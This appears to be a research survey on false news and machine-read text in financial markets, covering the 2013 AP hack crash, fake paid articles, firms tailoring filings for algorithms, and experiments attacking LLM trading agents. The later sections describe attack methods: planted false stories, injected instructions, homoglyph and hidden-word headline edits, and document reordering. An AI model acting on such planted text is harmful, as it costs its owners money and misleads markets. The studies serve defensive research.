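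The main evidence on the other side comes from Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex. He told Gandel that the first high-frequency traders reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. These traders use programs that normally respond within milliseconds, and Hunsader said most of those programs act only on specific releases, such as the monthly jobs figures. He concluded that people made the first trades and that programs joined in once prices began to move. Some of Dawn's experts had a similar theory that people briefly stopped buying while they read the tweet, and programs treated the pause as a signal to sell.

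The argument from speed is weaker than it sounded at the time, because the fall took more than two minutes and a person can read a dozen words and press a button in a few seconds. The 15-second delay is better evidence, but it isn't decisive, because a program might have waited to see whether other accounts repeated the news. Differences between clocks also matter over such a short delay. Baldauf and Mollner were unsure how closely the timestamps of Twitter and the Toronto exchange matched, so they started their own measurement ten seconds early.

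Their study has the most detailed trading data on the episode, from 2,367 securities in Toronto. Of the securities they could classify, 489 fell after the tweet, 219 rose and 1,405 did not move. Mining stocks tended to rise and bank stocks to fall, which is a sensible response to a terrorist attack. Automated traders could have produced this pattern by reading the tweet or by copying price movements in related markets.

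Baldauf and Mollner mainly studied liquidity providers, traders who post standing offers to buy and sell. When bad news arrives, an old offer to buy lets others sell at a price that is now too high. Fast firms cancelled such offers sooner and then got to the front of the queue at the new prices, while slower firms were left buying at outdated prices. Relative to a slower firm, a faster one gained about 79 Canadian cents per second from its standing offers in the moments after the tweet. If enough buyers withdraw at once, prices can fall sharply with fairly little selling. The data cannot identify the first seller, because they show which broker handled a trade and not which client ordered it.

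Some programs evidently read the tweet but did not trade on it. Rogow describes traders whose software compared it with other news sources, the location of tweets and the wider market, and stopped trading when nothing confirmed the story. But Carrier Management (2013) notes that firms which scanned Twitter for investors had clients who often put speed first. If the news had been true, a firm that delayed it to check would have put those clients at a disadvantage.

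Regulators could demand trading records. The Daily Dot reported that the US derivatives regulator was examining trades in 28 futures contracts over the five minutes, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, made separate inquiries. No public account has since established who sold first, whether that seller had read the tweet, or how much of the fall came from programs that read text. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, an academic article on the episode, says causal claims are difficult because everything happened so fast and the trading programs were secret. The most likely explanation is that people or keyword programs made a few early sales and programs that followed prices reacted on a much larger scale, but the proportions are unknown.

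### The tariff headline, April 2025

On the morning of Monday 7 April 2025, US shares were falling for a third trading day after President Trump had announced steep new tariffs. A Fox News interviewer asked his economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause, and Hassett replied that the president would decide. Shortly after 10:10 a.m., accounts on X posted in capital letters that Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. One of the accounts, called Walter Bloomberg, had a large following among traders but no connection with the Bloomberg news service.

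The television channel CNBC put the claim on screen within minutes, and Reuters then published it, citing CNBC. In about ten minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 gained roughly $2.4 trillion in value, nearly 18 times what the index had lost in 2013. The White House called the report fake news, and most of the gain disappeared soon afterwards.

In this case, journalists were misled too. CNBC later said that it had aired unconfirmed information while rushing to report on the market's moves, so the price changes had helped spread the headline that was supposed to explain them. A trader might reasonably have taken CNBC's report as confirmation, although it probably came from the same few posts.

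Nobody has shown where the headline came from. The most natural explanation is that someone garbled Hassett's interview, but it could also have been a deliberate fake. Prices may have begun to rise before the first known posts. If they did, the claim could have been circulating somewhere less visible, or the market could simply have been rebounding from a steep fall. As in 2013, the public record shows much more about who published the claim than about who traded on it, so the role of programs is unknown. Buying on the claim also proved less mistaken than it seemed that afternoon, because two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, excluding China.

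### Paid articles and human investors

Attackers can profit from false text even when no trading program reads it. Some of the best data on fake financial articles come from an SEC investigation of stock promoters who paid writers to praise small companies on investment websites such as Seeking Alpha, often under false names and without disclosing the payment. The investigation identified specific articles as paid promotion, so researchers could compare them with ordinary ones.

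*Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) found that the fraudulent articles increased trading by individual investors and raised share prices. When the SEC made the fraud public, these investors traded less in response to all articles on the sites, including honest ones. The effects were clearest for small companies.

*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* (Clarke et al., 2021) found that fake articles on Seeking Alpha attracted more attention than genuine ones. Readers who left comments showed no sign of recognising the fakes, and the site's editors were only slightly better at spotting them. But the market as a whole reacted less to fake articles than to genuine ones, with a smaller rise in trading volume and a smaller change in price.

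Both studies mainly measure how people responded, using page views, comments and the trades of individual investors, and neither isolates programs that read the articles. Clarke and colleagues did test one automated reader, a machine-learning classifier, which could identify the fake articles from their language. This is encouraging, but the writers were trying to impress investors and get past an editor, and had no reason to disguise their style from a classifier. A writer who tried to fool a classifier might be harder to catch.

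### A natural experiment with wrong scores

An ideal test of the effect of machine reading would take a large set of news stories and change only the data that trading programs received about them. RavenPack, the news analytics vendor described in the first section, accidentally did something close to this.

RavenPack launched its fast scoring service in April 2009 and released improved versions in 2011 and 2012. It also ran each version on articles going back to 2004. Von Beschwitz and colleagues could therefore compare the relevance score that subscribers had received for an article and company with the score that the 2012 software would have given. When the two differed, they treated the newer one as correct. Both scores were based on the same text, so a reaction that followed the old score had to come from traders who used it.

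Suppose an article mentioned an airline only in passing, and the software gave it a relevance score of 95 for that airline in 2010, while the 2012 version gave it 20. A human reader would see that the article hardly concerned the airline, but a program relying on the 2010 score would treat it as important news and might trade.

The researchers compared the wrongly flagged articles with the same kind of article from before April 2009, when no trader was receiving the scores. Comparing them with articles that both versions had scored as unimportant would have been unfair, because the wrongly flagged ones did matter somewhat more. After the launch, share prices moved further in the direction of RavenPack's tone score in the first five seconds. The correction came after about 30 seconds, roughly when a quick human reader would have finished the article, and most of the movement was gone after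 two minutes. The initial movement was statistically significant but the reversal was not, although the two were about the same size. The 2015 draft attributes this to the small number of wrongly flagged articles.

Articles that the old software had missed provide a stronger test. These were relevant to a company according to the 2012 version, but subscribers had received a low score or none at all. The researchers compared them with articles that both versions had flagged correctly. The combined sample contained 321,912 pairs of an article and a company. They measured how much of the price reaction came early:

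speed = |return in the first 5 seconds| / (|return in the first 5 seconds| + |return from 6 to 120 seconds|)

A stock that rises by 0.1% in the first five seconds and by another 0.3% in the rest of the two minutes has a speed of 0.1/0.4, or 25%. Five seconds is long enough for a program to trade on a score but too short for a person to read the article and act.

Correctly flagged articles had a speed 1.3 percentage points higher than missed ones, or about 10% relative to the average. They also had a 0.5-point (about 9%) higher share of trading volume in the first five seconds. Neither difference existed before April 2009, so it is unlikely that the correctly flagged articles were simply more exciting. This is the main reason to believe that the scores themselves changed how people's programs traded.

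Faster reactions made trading more expensive in the five seconds after a correctly flagged article, and a trade of a given size moved the price further. The researchers think ordinary traders become reluctant to post offers when somebody else may already have read the news. Slower firms faced the same disadvantage in Toronto in 2013.

The programs' owners also seem to have learned from results. Prices followed the scores more closely in industries where the scores had been accurate over the previous six months. Depending on how the researchers grouped the industries, a typical increase in past accuracy made the effect 57% to 100% stronger. If an attacker repeatedly fooled such a feed, traders would presumably give it less and less weight.

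All these effects were small. In the 2015 draft, the scores shifted the five-second return by about 0.45 basis points on average, less than half a cent on a $100 share. The draft nevertheless compared the price distortions to miniature flash crashes and warned that they could reduce market stability. Later versions used milder language. CAIA's *Inaccurate News Analytics*, a summary of the 2018 version, quotes its finding that the market is "quite resilient" to inaccurate scores. The abstract of the 2020 published version, by von Beschwitz and colleagues, calls the distortions small and drops the word "causal", though it still describes an effect independent of the news content.

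The study is the best available evidence that trading programs act on text and sometimes act wrongly. It does not settle what happened in 2013, when a single sentence concerned the whole market, or measure how well a deliberate attack would work. The errors it relies on were spread over many articles that nobody had written to fool the software, whereas an attacker could choose the company, the moment and the words. RavenPack was also reading a professional newswire, where a stranger could not simply post.

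The published version adds that the scores had their greatest effect on press releases, which the newswire carried word for word from the companies. In 2018 von Beschwitz and colleagues attributed this to press releases being timelier and easier for software to interpret. By 2020 they instead thought the software was particularly good at "seeing through" the positive spin that companies put on their own news. If so, spin misled programs that read press releases less than their makers might have feared, at least while most companies were still writing for people.

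## Do companies write differently when machines read their reports?

A company that knows software will score its annual report has a reason to choose words that score well. It can do so without stating anything false, which makes the practice harder to spot than a hoax or a hacked account.

The main evidence comes from reports that US companies filed between 2004 and 2016. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether companies with more automated readers began to avoid words that such software counted as negative.

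### Counting the machine readers

US public companies file annual and quarterly reports with the SEC, which publishes them on EDGAR, its online database. EDGAR's logs record the internet address behind each download. Cao and colleagues classed an address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day, because few people open that many. They also included the web crawlers that the logs already identified, and counted downloads in the first seven days after a report appeared.

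By this measure, machine downloads grew from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, or from 39% to 78% of all downloads. The researchers estimated how many machine readers a company could expect for its next report by taking the logarithm of the average number of machine downloads of its reports over the previous four quarters. Because the estimate used only earlier reports, the new report's wording could not affect it.

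A download doesn't prove that a program analysed the text, and the researchers call their count an upper bound. They traced some of the busiest addresses to investors. Two quantitative hedge funds, Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, had the most downloads, with over 500,000 each. But the top 20 investors together made only about 2.5 million downloads in 13 years, compared with 165 million in 2016 alone. The rest could have come from data vendors, academics or investors with untraceable addresses.

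Still, the measure seems to capture something real, because trading started sooner after reports with more expected machine readers. When the measure was one standard deviation higher, the first trade in the profitable direction came 13 to 22 seconds sooner. These reports were also easier for software to parse, an adaptation few investors would object to. To illustrate the difference, Cao and colleagues compare a 2005 report by the restaurant chain Applebee's, in which nothing in the code marked where a table began, with a 2012 report by Bank of Hawaii that labelled every row and cell.

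### A word list as a before-and-after test

Researchers used to measure the tone of a report by counting words from a psychological dictionary developed at Harvard for general English. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald found that almost three-quarters of the dictionary's negative words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in a financial report. In 2011 they published word lists made for finance, which became the leading choice for software that scores financial text.

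Suppose a company writes that revenue "declined" from $100 million to $96 million. "Declined" is on the Loughran-McDonald list of negative words. The company could give the same facts without using a listed word by writing that revenue was $96 million, compared with $100 million a year earlier.

If companies were writing for software that used the new list, those with many machine readers should have cut the listed words after 2011 but not before. The Harvard list serves as the comparison. It had been available since 1996 and nothing happened to it in 2011, so a general shift towards cheerful writing should have reduced the words on both lists. Cao and colleagues estimated

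N = β₁(M × Post) + β₂M + controls + company effect + year effect + e

where N is the percentage of negative words in a report and M is the logarithm of expected machine downloads. Post is 1 for reports from 2012 onwards and 0 for those up to 2010, with 2011 left out. The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the year effect removes changes that affected all of them equally. That leaves β₁ to show how much the link between machine readers and negative words changed after the list came out.

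For the Loughran-McDonald list, β₁ was −0.050. A one-standard-deviation rise in machine downloads (1.763 in M) was therefore associated with an additional fall of about 0.09 percentage points (1.763 × 0.050) in the share of listed words. A version that compared companies within industries gave 0.11. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) rounds the result to 0.1. For the Harvard list, β₁ was slightly positive (+0.029), which could mean that some writers replaced Loughran-McDonald words with synonyms that only the Harvard list counts.

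### Is a tenth of a percentage point a lot?

In the average report, 1.63% of the words are on the negative list. A fall of 0.1 percentage points would take a 10,000-word report from 163 listed words to 153, and no human reader would notice. The middle half of all reports lie between 1.19% and 1.98%, so the change equals about an eighth of that range. It could move a company up a few places in a ranking by tone, but it would hardly make a report on a bad year seem positive.

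The effect is statistically clear but small, and the rise in machine readers behind it is large. M is a logarithm, so an increase of one standard deviation means nearly six times as many downloads. Much of that spread comes from the growth of downloads over the whole period, so two companies in the same year would usually differ by less.

### Could something else explain it?

Companies with many machine downloads tend to be large, with heavily traded and volatile shares. The company effect controls for lasting differences of this kind, but not for any event after 2011 that affected these companies more than others.

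Cao and colleagues controlled for human downloads. They also compared the third of reports with the most expected machine readers to the third with the fewest. The gap between the two word counts followed parallel trends in both groups until 2011, then diverged. The 2011 date is slightly imprecise because Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009, though other researchers had cited it only ten times before 2011.

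The recovery from the financial crisis is a more serious rival explanation. The words that became rarer after 2011 include "restructuring", "restatement" and "closure", and companies may have had fewer of these to report. The result held when the researchers controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, but there are many other kinds of bad news. The comparison with the Harvard list also does less to rule out this explanation than it seems to. Most of the Harvard list's negative words are neutral in finance, so a real improvement in business could reduce the Loughran-McDonald count and leave the Harvard count almost unchanged. Companies using the new list to sound better to human investors could produce the same pattern.

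Evidence about motives makes deliberate editing more plausible. The shift away from listed words was about 40% smaller in industries with a high risk of lawsuits, where managers have more to fear from being caught misleading readers. It was larger among companies about to raise money, though that difference was only marginally significant. At least one executive, Luke Ellis, then head of the investment firm Man Group, has admitted to being coached to avoid phrases that algorithms might pick up. Some companies probably did edit for machines, but it is unclear how much of the 0.1 points this explains.

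### BERT and executives' voices

A single word list is a narrow basis for a general claim, so Cao and colleagues looked for the same behaviour after Google's 2018 release of BERT, a language model that takes account of word order and context. The download logs ended in 2017, so they used other measures of machine readership. One was the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. Another was the supply of IT graduates in the states where its investors had their headquarters, which a company can hardly influence.

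Companies that scored higher on either measure cut the share of negative sentences in their management discussion more after BERT appeared. In the published version of *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues cite this as support for their main result. The support is fairly weak because 2019 is the only year in the data after BERT appeared. The researchers also scored the sentences with a finance version of BERT from a 2020 paper, so companies writing in 2019 were probably not testing their drafts on that exact model.

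The team also used software that rates emotion in voices to analyze 43,462 recordings of earnings calls from 2010 to 2016. A one-standard-deviation rise in machine downloads was associated with a voice 0.28 standard deviations more positive, even after controlling for how far earnings had beaten forecasts. The link with excitement was much weaker. The test doesn't compare calls before and after a particular date, and human listeners also like a confident voice, so the positive tone may not have been aimed at machines.

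### When the reader is a large language model

There is no published list of words to avoid when writing for an LLM, but a company can run a draft through the same models its investors use and revise it based on the output. Small changes in tone may matter more than they used to. *Bloated Disclosures* (2023) found that GPT-3.5's summaries exaggerated the tone of the original, whether positive or negative.

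A company may be able to influence an automated reader without changing the words of its report. Bradford Levy, who studies AI and financial markets at the University of Chicago, has his students try to get a more favourable response from an LLM by reordering an annual report. They can move paragraphs but not rewrite them. For example, they can put section seven, which in a standard annual report contains the managers' own account of the year, at the front. This exploits the fact that some models are less likely to use text in the middle of a long document. Another group of students then tries to undo the bias.

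Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) describes the exercise but gives no success rates for either group and doesn't name the models. It also says that some companies already draft filings so that AI models will miss or play down bad news, but it doesn't identify any of them. The exercise is good evidence that the weakness exists, but investors can learn little from it about how much to worry.

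The study that comes closest to measuring whether companies write for machines in real filings is small. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As*, Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University describes asking ChatGPT and Gemini to score 80 management discussions from 20 large companies. One score covered signs of writing for machines, such as structured formatting and an impersonal tone, and the other covered signs of manipulation, such as upbeat language despite poor results. The first score rose steadily from 2021 to 2024, and by 2024 over 60% of the companies scored high on both. But the study did not measure who read the reports, and structured formatting also helps human readers. The two models mostly agreed, which shows that the scoring is consistent but doesn't establish that it detects intent.

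No 2026 study seems to have tested whether companies are changing real filings to influence LLMs. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) analyses recent filings, but only for how companies discuss their own use of AI. Passages about AI grew about sixfold between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, while passages describing AI in actual use grew about threefold. A program that counted mentions of AI would overestimate how much companies had adopted it, whatever their reasons for mentioning it.

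Repeating the 2011 test would also be harder now, because companies use LLMs to write. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was relatively positive but did not appear to help managers mislead investors. If reports become more positive, the cause could be LLM drafting rather than an effort to appeal to machine readers.

### Saying less to an AI reader

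Companies can also respond to AI readers by withholding information. In *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, Bertomeu and colleagues model a manager who knows the company's value and either discloses it truthfully or says nothing. Human investors sometimes overlook a disclosure, so when they see none, they can't be sure the company is hiding something. The model's AI reader never overlooks a disclosure, but when there is none it hallucinates a plausible figure unrelated to the truth, which investors cannot distinguish from a real one.

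In equilibrium, companies disclose only if their value is above a threshold τ, which satisfies

p(1 − q)(τ − P) = (1 − p)(1 − F(τ))(μ − τ)

Here p is the probability that the reader is a person, q is the chance that the person misses a disclosure, and P is the price when the person sees no disclosure. F(τ) is the share of companies below the threshold, and μ is the average value. The left side is what a company at the threshold gains from disclosing to people, and the right side is what it gains from not disclosing to an AI.

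Suppose company values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and people miss one disclosure in five. If only people read the reports, companies worth less than about 31 stay silent. That threshold rises to about 39 if an AI does half the reading, and to 50 if it does all of it. In the last case, a company worth 45 would prefer silence because the figures the AI invents for silent companies average 50. Investors respond by discounting every good figure they see, which also makes honest disclosure less rewarding.

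To check the assumption about hallucination, Bertomeu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the 2020 earnings forecasts of 100 companies, 100 times each. It invented a forecast in 61.5% of the answers about companies that had issued none. For companies that had issued one, it gave none in 23.3% of the answers. The model was answering from memory, so a current system that can search the filings should do better.

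The researchers then looked at what companies did after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Companies covered by analysts with technical backgrounds, who were presumably more likely to use AI, issued fewer forecasts than other companies, a drop of 19.8% of the average forecasting rate. The researchers acknowledge that AI may have affected these companies in other ways. Their data end in 2023, and the effect may have shrunk since then, because in their model companies disclose more as hallucinations become rarer.

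### Why true statements are hard to police

A company that replaces "declined" with two revenue figures still tells investors that revenue fell, and one that moves a lawsuit to the middle of its report still discloses it. Forecasts are voluntary, so a company can leave them out. Neither a fact-checker nor a filter for injected instructions would flag these changes, because they involve no false claims or commands.

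Intent is as hard to prove here as it is with web pages, because honest advice can lead to the same edits as an attempt to exploit automated readers. DFIN's *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a firm that helps companies with their filings, recommends clear headings, consistent terms and exact figures in place of phrases like "significantly more than". It warns against promotional language and tells companies to monitor how AI summaries present them and look for inaccuracies. But even an honest company will probably correct a summary that is too negative sooner than one that is too positive.

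Investors can protect themselves by giving tone less weight, but they then lose whatever honest information it carried. Cao and colleagues found that the Loughran-McDonald score predicted share returns less well after 2011, as expected if companies had learned to game it. But such signals often stop working once researchers publish them, because traders start to use them.

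## Can false news steer a trading agent built on a language model?

News analytics software only scores an article, but an agent built on a language model also chooses the trade, so one false sentence can lead directly to an order.

Ordinary investors can now use such agents. In 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents from other companies to their accounts. Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have introduced agents too. They also cite Robinhood's figure of more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. Accounts can differ greatly in size, so the count is a poor guide to how much money the agents control.

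### A test on 15 stocks

The most detailed test of false news is *Fake News, Real Crashes*, which Wang and Saxena published in October 2026. Their agent is about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which is instructed to follow price trends. The attacker cannot see or change any part of the agent and can only post text that ends up in its news feed.

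The researchers first recorded how the agent would trade each of 15 US stocks when given an ordinary feed. It would buy five and leave the other ten alone. They then added one piece of adversarial text to the feed and ran the agent again. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the trade changed. This includes any change in the action or the number of shares, even one an attacker wouldn't want. Of the successes, 95% changed the action, for example from holding to selling, rather than only the number of shares. Random variation doesn't explain these changes, because 150 repeat runs without adversarial text all produced the original trade.

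The whole study covers about 10,000 decisions. In its main comparison, false or slanted information changed the trade in 62% of 3,750 trials, while injected instructions did so in 14% of 3,000. Concrete false claims, such as the arrest of a chief executive, changed the trade most often, in 79% of trials. Fake panels of technical indicators did so in 65%, and vague statements about market mood in 51%. Wang and Saxena think the injected instructions worked less often because, unlike false news, they conflicted with the agent's fixed trading goal.

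The two categories are less distinct than they sound. One of the five kinds of "information" presents a few selected indicators and tells the agent to decide on those alone, which is close to an injected instruction. A quarter of the injected instructions tried to misuse tools that this agent didn't have. Excluding those attempts, the success rate for instructions rises to 16%. The main trials also marked the added text as adversarial, which no real attacker would do. Wang and Saxena later repeated some of the false news trials without the label, but not the injected instruction trials, so it is unclear how large the gap between the two categories would be in a realistic feed.

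The number of trials also makes the evidence look broader than it is. All 3,750 trials with false information concern the same 15 decisions, one per stock, on a single trading day. The researchers tested each of 25 texts ten times on every decision. This is a good way to compare texts, but it provides little evidence of how the agent would behave in a different market.

### What made a false story work

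The agent's existing plan mattered a great deal. A fake indicator panel changed the trade 91% of the time when the agent was going to hold, but only 12% of the time when it was going to buy, where the genuine indicators already supported buying. Concrete false claims worked in both situations, 69% and 100% of the time. The success rate also varied by stock, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. Each stock had only one starting plan that day, so the data can't fully separate the effect of the plan from that of the stock.

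In another test, the agent already owned the shares, and false news never changed its trade. The agent was going to sell anyway, and the false story only pushed it toward selling, so the result doesn't show that the agent was protected from false news.

False good news tended to work better than false bad news. A false report of strong earnings succeeded 71% of the time and one of weak earnings 22%, probably because an agent with no shares often has no trade to make on bad news. When stories about specific events changed the trade, 87% of the changes went in the direction the story implied.

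Two short texts, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about a finance chief's resignation, changed the trade in every run on all 15 stocks. Removing either the source or the signs of urgency from the arrest story cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. Adding a phrase that marked a story as unconfirmed reduced success by 60–80%.

Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to the look of breaking news rather than to evidence. This may be right, but the drop to zero comes from one stock, with five runs per wording. One of the "source" cues they removed was a mention of a trading halt, which is also a factual claim about the market, so the edited story contained less evidence as well as looking less official. Some sensitivity to sources is also sensible, since a careful human trader would give less weight to an undated, unattributed rumour.

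The agent did check which company a story was about, and changed its trade only 7% of the time when the researchers gave it a false story about a different company. But when they surrounded a false story with up to 240 other headlines, the story still steered the agent every time. Those headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the story. The agent also had no tools, so it couldn't search for a second report of the arrest. An agent that can search the web might do better if its owner gives it time to look.

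### Larger models and teams of agents

A larger model resisted some attacks better. On a set of five strong texts, GPT-4o changed its trade 44% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. Fake indicator panels no longer worked at all, because the larger model detected that they contradicted the real indicators. The concrete false claims, which contradicted nothing in its input, still succeeded 93% of the time. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, changed its trade about as often as GPT-4o overall (45%). The false claims succeeded less often against it (43%), but the fake panel succeeded more often (60%).

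The adversarial label mattered a lot for one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never changed its trade when the false story carried the label but did so 46% of the time when the same story appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed. The other three models in this test, from OpenAI and Google, changed their trades 60–72% of the time without the label. The researchers used only three stocks and the 12 texts that had worked best on their original agent, so these are rates for hand-picked attacks.

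Wang and Saxena also divided the work among several agents. In the same test, false information changed a single agent's trade 75% of the time. The rate fell to 9% in a star-shaped pipeline, where three analysts read the feed separately, another agent combined their reports, and a trader acted on the result. A simple chain of analyst, risk reviewer and trader gave 28%. But when three analysts debated for two rounds before the trader decided, the rate was 74%, about the same as for a single agent. Wang and Saxena think the debate made the false story look like a consensus, while the trader in the star pipeline received a more cautious summary.

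The 9% may partly reflect general caution, since a team that discounts every dramatic story would also score well on this test. Wang and Saxena checked that the star traded as often as the single agent on an ordinary feed, but only one of the eight stocks produced a trade. They didn't test the star with a true report of an arrest, so the result doesn't show that it can tell true news from false.

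Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* that how much a team helps against false news can depend on whether the news is meant to cause buying or selling. One design took a majority vote among three analysts. On GPT-4.1, false news meant to cause selling succeeded on 0.7% of the days when it could have changed the decision. False news meant to cause buying succeeded on 44%. On about 45% of those days, at least one of the unaffected analysts already favoured buying, so a single misled analyst could create a majority for buying.

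### Headlines altered where people cannot see it

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, studied an attacker who can alter the headlines of genuine articles. Their trading system is closer to traditional news analytics than to an agent. FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, scores the tone of each headline, and fixed rules combine the score with a price forecast to choose a trade. They tested the system on ten large US stocks in a backtest, which replays a strategy on historical prices. Without an attack, it started with $1 million and earned 19.2% over 14 months.

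One attack replaced letters in a company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same. In 99% of cases, the software then failed to match the story to the company and ignored it. The other attack hid a few negative words in the headline's code, which reversed the tone score for 66% of headlines. The hidden words manipulated the score without giving the model any instructions, much as hidden keywords manipulated rankings in early search spam.

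Each simulation altered one stock's headlines on one day, and the researchers tried every combination of stock and day. On average, the final return fell by 3.7 percentage points with the Cyrillic letters and 3.2 with the hidden words. The study's abstract reports a loss of up to 17.7 points, which is the worst single case and came from altering Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. The abstract describes the return as annual, but the backtest covered 14 months. Altering Nvidia headlines on 29 February raised the return by 4.6 points.

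An early change to one trade affects how much money is available for later ones, so small differences can grow over 14 months. Comparing the effect of the altered headlines with that of harmless random changes to a day's trades would help show how much harm the headlines did.

The attack's effect depended heavily on the model. With OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the Cyrillic attack changed the final return by an average of 0.5 percentage points in either direction. The average change was 2.0 points for GPT-5 and about 4 for two models specialised in finance. However, one of the specialised models earned the most without an attack, 19.5% against 16.8% for o3, so an investor might have to give up some profit for safety.

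A simple filter that converted the Cyrillic letters back stopped that attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. Other lookalike characters could still get through. Detecting swapped letters is still easier than detecting false news, because the change is visible in the text's code and nobody has to find out what really happened.

The main practical obstacle is getting access to the headlines. An attacker would have to work for a publisher, break into one, or intercept its articles on the way to the trading system. Rizvani and colleagues asked 27 finance professionals whether manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, and 24 thought this at least somewhat realistic. The survey measured opinion and did not count actual incidents.

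### Why the success rates cannot be compared

Other experiments produced different numbers. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked a Bitcoin trading agent on 60 days of data from 2023. Their software made small changes to real news, such as altering a figure or reversing the direction of a price move, and learned from the agent's responses which changes worked. It could also alter the agent's own instructions to make it overconfident or afraid of losses. The attack changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.67%).

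Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured how fake news affected agents' returns, rather than their trades, in *TradeTrap*. They gave agents $5,000 to trade about 100 US stocks over one month of historical data. An agent that chose its own tools earned 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with coordinated fake news.

| Study | What the attacker could do | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
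| Wang and Saxena | Post one text | Any change in action or quantity | 62% |
| Na and colleagues | Replace 10% of news articles | A change to the attacker's chosen action | 19–22% |
| Liu and colleagues | Edit news daily, learn from responses, alter instructions | Any change in action | 27% |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Alter one stock's headlines for a day | Change in return over 14 months | −3.7 and −3.2 points on average |
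| Yan and colleagues | Replace news and social media posts | Return over one month | 5.3%, against 11.6% with genuine news |

Suppose an attacker wants an agent to buy a stock it would otherwise hold. If a false story makes the agent sell instead, Wang and Saxena would count the attack as a success, as would Liu and colleagues, but Na and colleagues would count it as a failure. If the agent was going to buy 100 shares and the story makes it buy 50, only Wang and Saxena would count that as a success. Na and colleagues would exclude that day because the agent was already going to buy.

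The models and markets also differ, so the table can't show which agent is safest. Even within a study, how false news compares with injected instructions depends on the set-up. Na and colleagues found that injected instructions succeeded 24–30% of the time, slightly more often than false news, though the difference was not statistically significant. This isn't a clean comparison either, because the instructions reached an analyst that read social media, while the false news reached one that read articles. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat Wang and Saxena's 14% as a general property of trading agents.

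### Did the changed trades lose money?

Trades changed by false news often cost the agent's owner nothing. Wang and Saxena ran a two-month backtest on six stocks, in which the agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. Repeated false good news left it $1,309 better off on average than without the attack, mostly because one of the stocks rose sharply. Repeated false bad news left it $309 worse off. In both cases the attacker controlled the direction of the trades, but whether they made money depended on how the stock prices moved.

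In the Bitcoin experiment, the agent earned 23.5% without an attack and 22.3% under the strongest one. Three weaker attacks from other researchers raised its return to between 40% and 53%. Over 60 days of trading a volatile asset, a few different decisions can easily raise or lower the return by a large amount, so these higher returns don't mean that false news is good for traders.

Na and colleagues changed single decisions in a $100,000 portfolio and found that a typical successful attack with false news had no effect on its final value. But repeated attacks did reduce returns. Without an attack, the researchers' majority-vote team beat buying and holding the same assets by 12.3 percentage points. Repeated false news meant to cause buying cut that lead to 0.3 points.

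In the test by Yan and colleagues, the agent with fake news also did worse than one with no news, which earned 7.8%. They suggest that fake news affected a second agent less because its rules limited how much it could put into any one stock. That agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.8% with fake news, but they report no run of it with genuine news, so their suggestion is hard to judge.

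Liu and colleagues also tested a defence, which was to give the agent a summary of recent price history along with the news. False news then changed 11 of its 60 decisions instead of 16, a difference small enough to be chance. Price history is a sensible check on a report that a price has just collapsed, but it is less useful for checking news of an event that traders haven't heard about yet.

All these backtests use historical prices, so the agent's orders never affect the market. This is reasonable for a small account trading a large stock, but it doesn't show what would happen if many agents sold together. Some also ignore trading costs, which makes frequent trading look cheaper than it is.

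### Newer models and old hoaxes

Wang and Saxena argue that cheap, fast models are the realistic target, because news loses its value within minutes and a small investor won't pay much for each decision. But their own agent makes only one decision per trading day, so a slower model would have had enough time. This makes tests on newer models important.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena tested three models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares and received the stock's latest prices. In half the cases it also received an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. With the report, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold in every case, usually the whole position. Without it, Luna never traded, and the others sold only in some cases where the price had fallen.

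The researchers then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. All three models sold everything in response to a version of the false Emulex press release from 2000. After the false Associated Press tweet from 2013, DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases and Gemini in 96%, while Luna almost always held and wrote that the news needed confirmation. Luna did the same after a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It was also the only model that never sold after a fake tweet from the drug company Eli Lilly.

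Gemini's result depended on the researchers' replacement of Barack Obama's name in the Associated Press tweet with "the President". When they restored his name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. It was apparently drawing on its training data. Any test that uses old news has this problem, because a model may seem careful only because its training data included how the story ended. Na and colleagues avoided this by using only market data from after their models' training had ended.

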